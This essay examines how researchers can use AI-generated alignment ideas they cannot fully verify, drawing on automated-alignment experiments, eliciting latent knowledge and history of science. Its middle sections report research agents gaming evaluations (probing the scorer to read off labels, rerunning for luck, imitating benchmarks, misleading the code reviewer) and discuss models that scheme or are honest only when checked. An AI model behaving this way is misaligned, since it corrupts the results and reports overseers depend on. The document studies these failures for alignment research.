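# The value of AI-generated alignment ideas that humans cannot fully verify

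## What it means that an alignment idea cannot be fully checked

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people instructing them. The term concerns a system's motives, not its competence or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned system may try to carry out a request but be too stupid to succeed, and that a system running a huge phishing campaign for a scammer is, in this narrow sense, aligned with the scammer. Fortune (2026) uses a broader definition that also requires models to adhere to human values. Alignment researchers train models to deceive less, look inside them for signs of hidden aims, build tests that might expose misbehaviour, and argue about what could go wrong with systems nobody has built yet.

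Few people do this. Transformer estimates that about 100 researchers were thinking full time about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them.

AI companies plan to make up the shortfall with AI. OpenAI announced the plan in 2023, when its Superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team reasoned that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, the team's co-lead, said he expected the machine-learning field at large to automate the design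 and running of experiments. His own team would have to automate the rest, including coming up with research directions and ideas about what might work.

That team no longer exists, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, but both companies have kept the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to go further partly because automated research "could help us solve alignment". In an August 2026 post, Anthropic called automated alignment research increasingly important if safety work is to keep pace with AI that has begun to build itself.

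The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, has made the fullest case for automating alignment research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI and another in which it speeds up the work of handling such AI safely. If the first loop accelerates sharply while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour, humans will probably run out of time. They may not have long, since thezvi, in the November 2026 newsletter issue *AI #193*, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

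AI systems now propose alignment ideas, and people have to decide what to do with them. An "idea" here is anything an AI proposes (a hypothesis, a method, a question, a framing of a problem, an objection) before anyone relies on its being right. Often the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is right, for reasons that vary.

### How researchers check alignment work

Carlsmith sorts research by the means people have for evaluating it. A lot of alignment work answers to experiment. One of his examples is a 2025 result by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model against the bad intentions it expressed in its written reasoning and found that the training hid the cheating without removing it. A sceptic can rerun that. Other work answers to formal methods, meaning mathematics and logic, where a reader can go through a proof line by line. People have a decent record at this even without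 proof-checking software. (A proof settles only the theorem, of course. Whether the theorem's definition of "safe" matches what anyone wanted from safety is a separate matter.)

Carlsmith calls the remainder conceptual research. People evaluate such work by thinking and arguing about it, and no answer ever confirms or refutes their judgment. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he lists early proposals for supervising AI through debates between AI systems, analyses of how a trained model might acquire goals of its own, attempts to formalise what an agent is, and overall strategies for safety. He thinks humanity has a weaker record of judging conceptual research than of judging science, so he is more hopeful about automating work that experiments and proofs can check.

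His definition classifies research as conceptual by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because people could test it with predictions and mathematics. The category also depends on whether a test is available when somebody needs the verdict, so what belongs in it can change over time. For example, people could once only argue about hypotheses concerning models that feign good behaviour, but researchers began to test them as models grew capable enough to show the behaviour.

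A later division cuts the field up by what it would take to automate each part. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in November by the research organisation Forethought, separates these kinds of work:

- Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what the researchers are aiming for.
- Conceptual alignment research improves that notion, and the understanding of how to reach it and how to measure it.
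- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He compares it to engineering, where empirical research is science.

Cotton-Barratt classes the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual work. This is surprising because, in current practice, the same people design the measurement and run the experiment, and the design is often the hardest part, so both would seem to be empirical work. He argues that it is easy to imagine AI agents automating everything else in empirical research while people still supply the metrics to aim at. Choosing those metrics is theoretical work, which lacks a verifiable signal of what counts as progress.

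A benchmark for honesty gives a precise score, but no score on it can show that the benchmark measures honesty. When Anthropic had Claude improve other models on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, the company cautioned that even its separate auditing tool, which simulates long adversarial conversations, provides only a proxy for misbehaviour in the real world. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly. If an AI proposes a new proxy, that proposal is therefore hard to check, even though all the later work that relies on it will look like ordinary experiment.

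Leike (2026) is less troubled by this. *Alignment is not solved* points to several areas where researchers can already measure progress, and suggests that elsewhere they could write a scoring rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it becomes hard to game. That may well be enough for a lot of useful work, but someone must still judge whether the refined rubric measures the right thing.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks, and fuzzy tasks that people judge badly

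Researchers describe this difference by calling tasks crisp or fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains these terms most carefully. A crisp task, such as proving a given result or writing the code for a given experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ.

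A task can be fuzzy, meaning it lacks clear criteria, and still be easy to supervise. Few people could write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one, so people can supervise an AI that labels buses. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their errors were random, but if they share a bias, a larger panel reaches the same wrong answer with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up.

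In alignment, the central task of this kind is judging how much a result on a proxy reveals about the property it stands for. An engineer who wants a more capable model can train it, run the benchmark, adjust and repeat. The equivalent for alignment would be to see whether a deployed model does something harmful, which nobody can safely do by trial and error. Tasks that seem well defined also require smaller judgements of the same sort. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to test for, how to build the test scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

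The companies concede most of this. Anthropic explained in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it had deliberately given Claude a problem with a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Leike wrote in January 2026 that his group had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on supervising stronger models had focused on them for much of 2025.

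### Four obstacles to a full check

People who call an alignment idea unverifiable may mean any of four things.

The simplest reason an alignment idea cannot be fully checked is that nobody has the time. By OpenAI's count, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. That figure covers all research, most of which has nothing to do with unverifiable ideas, but it gives a sense of how much there is to read. In Anthropic's August alignment study, the research agents left about 1,600 transcripts. A person could have read and judged any one of them, but the team had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read them for cheating, and it found attempts in 39. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, because Opus 4.8's own attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning. That may not hold for later models.

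Sometimes the decisive experiment is too dangerous to run. Suppose an AI proposes a training method meant to keep a superintelligent system from *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The direct test is to build the system, release it and watch. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on a patient is direct, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not hold in a patient. A firm that wants an AI to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one, learning at each step. Griffin worries that alignment may not allow such gradual steps, because failure at the last one would be a catastrophe nobody could undo. In a milder case, the experiment would be safe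 enough, but researchers have to wait because the model it needs does not exist yet.

Experts may also disagree about what success would look like. Carlsmith observes that researchers dispute which existing alignment work is any good, and that some consider conceptual work basically the only kind that matters while others consider it basically irrelevant. If an AI proposed a new formal definition of an agent, both camps could read it carefully and find no mistake, yet one could regard it as groundwork for everything else and the other as irrelevant. More reading time would not settle the disagreement, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would. Leike made a related point in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that fuzzy tasks might not have one crisp, correct answer.

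Finally, people may be unable to follow the argument. Bowkis and colleagues imagine AI systems that write their own *overall safety assessments* and drift towards concepts unfamiliar to humans. These assessments combine all the evidence to estimate how likely a new system is to be scheming. Anthropic calls the general prospect "alien science". In 2026 this was still mostly a forecast. Anthropic's researchers said they could interpret what their automated researchers had done and why, but that this might not last.

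Distinguishing these obstacles helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Money and better tools give reviewers more time to read. A missing experiment can sometimes be run later or replaced with a safer one. None of these remedies resolves disagreement over what counts as progress. For arguments too difficult for humans to evaluate, the main hope is to have AI systems break them into pieces that a person can judge, but nobody knows how well that would work. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way, however finely the work was divided.

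### Using an idea and relying on it

The value of an unverified idea depends on what people do with it. People *rely* on an idea when they act in a way that goes badly if the idea is wrong, such as deploying a model because of it. They can also use an idea without relying on it, most simply as a *lead*, which helps a researcher choose what to test or examine next.

Carlsmith draws the contrast in terms of stakes. Engineers can try again after a flawed idea spoils a training run, but they may not get a second try if the flawed idea is part of the case for believing that a powerful system will not do something catastrophic.

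An idea can be worth testing even if it is too likely to be wrong to use without a test. Let *p* be the probability that the idea is right. If testing it takes resources worth *c* and brings a benefit *V* when the idea is right, testing is worthwhile on average when *pV* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*V*. Someone who skips the test and relies on the idea gains *B* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, so relying on it is worthwhile on average only when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*). As an invented example, if a test takes resources worth a hundredth of the benefit of success, any idea with more than a 1% chance of being right is worth testing. If a failed deployment would lose 99 times what a successful one would gain, the idea needs more than a 99% chance of being right to justify deployment without a test. An idea with a 5% chance would therefore be worth testing, but far too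 risky to deploy untested.

People who value unverified ideas mostly have in mind uses where a wrong idea wastes an afternoon, while people who distrust them have in mind decisions where a wrong idea does lasting damage if it isn't caught. Both can be right about their own case. They disagree about whether an idea that starts as a lead, to be tested before anyone relies on it, stays one. The case for using unverified ideas as leads assumes that testing will catch the wrong ones. If a wrong idea passes a weak test and people then build on it, they are relying on it, perhaps without noticing when they started.

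### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose an AI system suggests to a research team that if a language model is honest on questions people can check, it will also be honest on questions they cannot. The proposed reason is that its answers to both draw on the same internal representation, a single pattern of activity in the network that encodes what the model takes to be true. If this were right, it would be very valuable, because developers could train for honesty on questions they can check and expect the model to be honest on the rest.

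The team can test part of this now. It can look for such a pattern on easy questions and see whether it predicts the model's answers on harder questions from other subjects. It can also alter the pattern and see whether honesty changes on both sets. Carlsmith describes a design for physics problems that the team could borrow. It would train the model on difficulty level 1, measure honesty on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3, where nobody can grade the answers. If honesty already breaks down between levels 1 and 2, the team will have strong evidence against the idea after little work.

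The team cannot test the final step, from the hardest questions that have an answer key to questions that have none. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. They add that training against existing honesty tests is no better than the tests. Every question in the team's experiments is, by construction, one that somebody can check, so a model that is always honest and a model that is honest only where it expects a check could produce identical results. The team can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by using questions whose answers the model has reason to think nobody knows, such as questions about research results that appeared after its training data ended. Carlsmith warns that this kind of evidence stops working if the model is scheming.

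A team that spends a week testing what it can of the honesty idea is treating the idea as a lead to investigate. If those tests go well and a company therefore accepts the model's assurance that its successor is safe, the company is relying on the part of the idea that nobody has tested.

There are three arguments for having alignment ideas before anyone can fully check them. First, researchers can treat them as leads and run the tests themselves. Second, an idea can help a researcher by changing how she describes or divides a problem, or by raising an objection she had missed, even if she doesn't trust its source. Third, where bad ideas are easy to discard, a large search is worthwhile even if it yields only a few good ones. Some critics argue that an idea nobody can check is worthless, because its recipients can't tell it from a bad one that sounds just as good. Others argue that such ideas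 do harm, because plausible errors use up limited attention and can contribute to a judgement that a system is safe.

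## Ideas as leads that researchers test themselves

The case for using unverified ideas as leads has two premises. The first is that whether a hypothesis is true doesn't depend on its source. The second is that researchers can often test a hypothesis without trusting whoever proposed it, because the result of an experiment or a proof check doesn't depend on the proposer's honesty or skill. For example, a chemist who hears from an unreliable source that two reagents react can mix them and see what happens. If both premises hold, an untrusted source can still supply useful ideas.

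Neither premise is about AI in particular, and philosophers of science were arguing about both long before AI systems proposed anything.

### Discovery, justification and pursuit

The philosopher Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that even great scientists' actual thinking is vague, disordered and skips steps. He thought no theory of knowledge could describe that process faithfully and also be logically complete, so he left it to psychology. He wanted the theory of knowledge to study a tidied version, the chain of steps that would justify the conclusion. He illustrated the difference by contrasting how a thinker finds a theorem with how he presents it to the public. Philosophers call these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, credits Reichenbach with introducing the distinction in those terms,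 though the idea is older.

On this view, a mathematician who dreamed a theorem needs the same proof as one who spent ten years deriving it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the point to neural networks. Nobody can tell what rules a large network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and many philosophers have concluded that scientists will struggle to justify claims based on those outputs. Duede replies that this is a problem only when scientists treat an output as a finding. If they use it to decide where to look, and then justify what they find by other means, the network's opacity doesn't matter.

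One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. A group of mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to an algebraic property known as its signature, but they had no idea how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%, so some connection probably existed. By measuring which inputs affected the predictions most, they narrowed the search to three quantities and conjectured a formula. The formula was wrong, since they could construct knots that violated it. They refined it and proved the new version, which holds that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

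|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, the slope is a new quantity that the mathematicians built from the three inputs, and vol and inj describe the size and narrowness of the space around the knot. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would stand even if the network had a bug.

Researchers decide whether to work on an idea before they decide whether to accept it. Duede notes that some philosophers, including Larry Laudan in 1981, divide discovery into coming up with a theory and pursuing it. Laudan argued that a theory can deserve pursuit before it deserves belief. If scientists had to believe a theory before they worked on it, they would rarely gather the evidence that might justify believing it. The network's 78% was a good reason to spend months looking for a formula, though far too weak to justify announcing one. As the earlier calculation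 showed, even an idea that is probably wrong can deserve a test if the test requires few enough resources.

Where an idea came from doesn't affect whether it is true, but it can be evidence of how likely it is to be true. An idea from a source with a good record is more likely to be right, so researchers who can't test everything have reason to consider the source when choosing among leads. But the source can't overrule the result of a good test.

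The second premise has a more serious gap. The crank can't change what happens in the flask, but an AI agent that proposes a method, writes its code and submits it for scoring may well be able to influence the score.

Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, doubts that discovery and justification are as separate as Duede's argument requires. He gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its backers funded it partly because its developers had given theoretical reasons, before any large-scale validation, to expect reliable predictions, and not only because it generated interesting hypotheses. People therefore already make judgements about reliability when they decide what is worth investigating.

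Rathkopf also argues that scientists can filter an AI system's errors only where they already know a good deal about the subject. Biologists know that some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, which helps them interpret AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. Meteorologists know the physics that any possible weather map must obey. Where people lack comparable knowledge, he thinks it may be impossible to build a reliable process around a generative model. This is a worry for alignment, a young field with few settled results. Researchers may be able to test an idea without relying on the AI that proposed it, but they still need to know what to measure. Anthropic has run two experiments on alignment problems where researchers had at least a reasonable idea of what to measure.

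### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

In the first experiment, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a problem meant to resemble people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak language model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. Researchers then train a larger, stronger model on those labels and hope it outperforms the weaker one. In the main version, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

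The measure of success was *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% on a test, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's wrong labels did not lower the student's score.

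Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, proposing ideas, running the experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. Their best PGR was 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000.

Several of the successful ideas came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One agent scored each training example by how well the teacher's label fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the examples, then trained on the higher-scoring half, which reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as "alien", and they might never have tried it if they had chosen ideas by how promising they sounded. They also found that when Claude produced a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many that seemed principled did not work. Both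 findings are reasons to test ideas rather than trust anyone's first impression of them, including Claude's.

The researchers then tested two of the ideas on mathematics and coding tasks, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not the method. Anthropic reported that the better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding.

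The most important trial for practical use was on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post calls it only one of the top ideas. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and it had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. The team tried only this idea, with a simple way of extracting the strong model's opinions, and suspects that its own set-up was at fault. That may be right, but an idea that recovered over three quarters of the gap between two small models still had no detectable effect on a large one. If researchers treat ideas as leads, this outcome is acceptable, because the company lost some computing time and didn't rely on the method for anything.

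The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher altogether.
- On coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the programs. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which groups were right more often.
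- Agents trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. By changing one answer and watching whether the score rose, they could read off the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

The team found and disqualified these entries. When it patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the abuse only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

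This is the gap in the second premise, because a test is independent of an idea's author only if the author can't interfere with it, and here the agents could. Harder test questions didn't solve the problem either. In mathematics and coding, some ideas that exploited a quirk of the data also did well on the harder questions, which had the same quirk. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on datasets that were not used in the search.

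### Fixes for ten known failures

A second experiment, from August 2026, included more precautions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with harmful requests when tricked into it. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude then checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip.

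The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. An ordinary average would give a method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps a respectable 53%. The geometric mean gives it zero, so an agent can't win by fixing two versions of a problem and ignoring the third.

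The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. On all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, the auditing tool. No one had selected methods by their Petri scores, so this was a fresh test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held up when the researchers applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

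This is much better evidence for the argument than the April result, because the methods passed tests that their authors had never seen. The study's claim has also narrowed. The team originally titled it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. The current version drops "reliably", limits the title to well-characterized failures, and refers to benchmarks or evaluations that the researchers specified in advance. This wording is more accurate because fallible humans choose the benchmarks and language models grade some of them.

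Scores for following instructions also fell with all ten failed methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The check meant to catch such damage let these methods through because it used too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented all of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

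This comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the ideas. The human researchers never saw results, so they couldn't revise their proposals. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, learned from each score and kept the best method, so luck also inflates their result. The ideas themselves may have differed little. In the published example for deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, but they differ in their refinements. A human researcher who had written such a proposal might have found similar refinements with 48 hours and a scoreboard.

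In another part of the study, 30 runs started from one of the human ideas and 30 chose their own direction. The two groups reached about the same level. In April, though, giving each agent a different and deliberately vague direction had helped a lot. The August team tried something similar on one failure by giving five agents five different human ideas. The search began wider, but within about 20 methods that advantage was gone and the agents had settled into one family of methods, as usual. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that human ideas are useless, since every run began with a review of published research, nearly all of it by people. Still, the result fits the first premise quite well. Who supplied the starting idea seems to matter little when agents can measure progress and have time to revise.

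In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating mentioned earlier, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its plan involved (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The precautions therefore worked, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents didn't make much effort to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

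### When the only test is a search for counterexamples

Both experiments gave the agents a score. The argument is harder to make for a problem without one, such as *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of what their method doesn't cover. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and is very good at predicting what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The camera image looks normal, but the system tracked the theft in detail, so its internal state contains the information that the diamond is gone. The owners want to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to use that information to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

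The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer themselves. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases: one that translates the system's information into plain language, and one that predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ when the camera has misled everybody, which is when the owners need the reporter most. The problem is to find a training method that reliably produces the first kind.

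No experiment today can settle whether a proposed method works, because the worry is about systems that know far more than their overseers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu instead test proposals by looking for counterexamples. A critic tries to tell a consistent story, however unlikely, in which the developers follow the proposal exactly and still get the wrong reporter. This strict rule will exclude some methods that would have worked in practice, but it saves researchers a lot of arguing about which stories are realistic.

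Suppose an AI system proposes training the reporter to answer with as little computation as possible, because the model it reports on already contains information about where the diamond is, and reading that off should be quicker than simulating a human observer. A critic might reply that the model could represent the vault as a huge arrangement of atoms and have no simple notion of "diamond". Translating that representation into an answer would then take an enormous amount of computation, while guessing what a person would make of a camera image might take very little, so the training would favour a reporter that simulates the human observer.

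The counterexample rules out the proposal, at least under the strict rule, without anyone having to trust the AI system. Following it is also much easier than judging whether the proposal was sound. An AI system could even supply the counterexample, since a reader can check whether the story is coherent. So even here, without an experiment or a proof, researchers can reject bad leads on grounds that most of them would accept.

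Now suppose the AI system revises its proposal, and a team of critics spends a month on the new version without finding a counterexample. How much this shows depends on how good the critics are. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the proposal is sound, and let *d* be the probability that the critics would have found a flaw if there was one. Assuming that a sound proposal always survives,

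P(sound, given that it survived) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

A proposal might start with a 5% chance of being sound. If the critics would catch 90% of flawed proposals, surviving their review raises that chance to about 34%. If they would catch half, it rises to just under 10%, and if they would catch one in ten, it barely changes.

For latent knowledge, nobody knows *d*. The team could try to measure it by giving the critics proposals with known flaws, but somebody has already found those flaws, so the estimate would probably be too high for unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Adding critics helps only if they have different blind spots. If an AI system keeps revising its proposal until the objections stop, it may arrive at one whose flaws these particular critics can't see. Passing review may therefore be weaker evidence for a fiftieth version than for a first, even though the fiftieth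 has survived more criticism.

The knot conjecture went through a similar search. Its first version failed, but the mathematicians proved the second, and the proof covers every hyperbolic knot, including those no one had tested. Researchers have no comparable way to settle the problem of latent knowledge, partly because they lack an agreed mathematical statement of what they would need to prove.

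A proposal that survives good critics is still valuable as a lead. At 34%, it would fall far short of the 99% required for the hypothetical deployment described earlier, but it would deserve a serious effort to state it precisely or test parts of it on small models.

### When the test measures a stand-in

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that even the good experiments measure only proxies, so an idea may raise a score without improving the property the score is meant to measure.

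The August study has some of the best evidence for this. In one variation, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The agents were scored on only one benchmark, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse by 11.9%. In a larger repeat with harmful requests, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others.

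The main experiment reduced this problem by scoring several dissimilar benchmarks together, but a weaker form of it remained. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard, using a scale of 1 to 10 on which lower is safer. On prompt injection, a method near the bottom scored 7.8, one in the middle 2.5, and the winner 2.1. On deception, the scores were 8.1, 5.4 and 5.7, in the same order. The untrained model had scored 7.5 on deception, so the bottom method was worse than no training. Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, and the audits showed little or no further improvement at the top. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to explain why. One possibility is that the small models were already near the limit of what they could learn.

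The same objection applies to the honesty idea from the earlier invented example, because the team could test only the half that concerns questions people can check.

The August result on deception is fairly close to that testable half. The winning method, which closed 82% of the gap, planted false statements about topics such as capital cities, chemical symbols and currencies, and trained the model to correct them. People can look up all of these facts, as they can the facts in an honesty benchmark with an answer key. Chen and colleagues also caution that models may lie under pressure and lie on instruction through different mechanisms, so fixing one may not fix the other. They chose hidden benchmarks that probe the same mechanism as the visible ones. A model that lies only where it expects no one to check might do so through a further mechanism, which none of these tests was designed to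 find.

To see how much a test of the checkable half is worth, suppose the team considers three possibilities before it starts. The model may be honest everywhere, as the idea predicts, it may be honest only where it expects a check, or its honesty may not carry over to new subjects at all. The team then tests the model on harder questions from subjects it wasn't trained on. The numbers in this example are invented.

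| Possibility | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Honest only where it expects a check | 15% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Honesty doesn't carry over | 80% | 25% | 50% |

The test is worth running. The model has a 60% chance of failing, in which case the team can drop the idea after a week. If the model passes, the chance that the idea is right rises from 5% to 12.5%. Passing a second test of the same kind, with fresh questions, would raise it to 20%.

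But it can never go above 25%, however many such tests the model passes. The first two possibilities predict the same result on every test, so the second stays three times as likely as the first. The tests can only rule out the third. A larger or more careful benchmark of checkable questions has the same limit.

The sceptic is therefore right that a string of good results could mislead the team, especially if it forgets the second possibility. The tests are still useful, because they rule out most wrong ideas with little effort and show which question remains. To get past 25%, the team needs a test on which the two surviving kinds of model would behave differently. It could use the questions about recent research suggested earlier, or look for cases where the model's internal pattern for truth disagrees with the answer it gives. Either test would need its own checks, since the model might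 guess that the answers exist, and the pattern might track what people believe instead of what is true.

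## New framings and objections as aids to a researcher's own thinking

The ideas so far have been claims that a team could at least partly test. Other ideas can help a researcher even if nobody ever confirms them. A *reframing* changes how she describes or divides a problem without claiming to solve it. An objection points to a step in her work that might be wrong.

Suppose a student is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and someone suggests pairing each small number with a large one. She notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all come to 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the total is 5,050. Her answer would be just as sound if the suggestion had come from an unreliable source. If someone then objects that she has counted a pair twice, she can check whether she did.

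This works as long as the student does the later reasoning herself and doesn't use the suggestion as a premise. In real research, the second condition often fails, because a framing tends to bring assumptions with it.

### Two false pictures in physics

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from a given quantity of heat. He adopted the dominant view that heat was caloric, an indestructible fluid. On that view an engine works like a waterwheel, letting caloric fall from a hot body to a cold one without using any of it up.

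Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, reconstructs Carnot's argument. With invented numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Take an engine that can run in reverse. Running forwards, it lets 100 units of heat fall from a boiler to a condenser and produces 30 units of work. In reverse, it consumes 30 units of work and lifts 100 units of heat back to the boiler.
2. Suppose a better engine could get 40 units of work from the same fall of heat.
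3. Let the better engine drive the reversible one backwards. All the caloric returns to the boiler, and 10 units of work are left over, produced from nothing.
4. That is impossible, so no engine can outperform a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. It makes no difference whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol or mercury.

However, heat is not a fluid, and engines convert some of it into work. On the modern account, the better engine takes 100 units of heat from the boiler, turns 40 into work and releases 60 into the condenser. The reversed engine takes 70 from the condenser, adds 30 units of work and returns 100 to the boiler. There are still 10 units of work left over, but they come from the 10 units of heat the condenser has lost, so Carnot's contradiction disappears. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found that the argument needed a further law. In one version,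 an engine must always release some heat at the lower temperature. The imagined pair of engines breaks that law, so Carnot's conclusion follows again.

Carnot therefore relied on his framing, and his original proof had a false premise. His conclusion survived because later physicists could derive it another way. Norton nevertheless calls the caloric theory a fortuitous error. Someone who thinks of an engine as turning heat into work will naturally imagine that the best engine turns all of the heat into work. Carnot thought of heat as falling, so he had to ask where it fell to, and this led him to the cold body.

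Philosophers disagree about how much the idea of a fluid contributed. Psillos (1994), in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat*, argued that Carnot's theory didn't depend on heat being a material substance. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replied that beliefs about that substance were central to the caloric theory's successes. The four steps above favour Psillos, because they assume only that heat is conserved, whatever it is made of. But that assumption is also false, and belief in an indestructible fluid is an obvious reason to make it, which supports Chang. Carnot could hardly have known in 1824 which parts of his theory would last.

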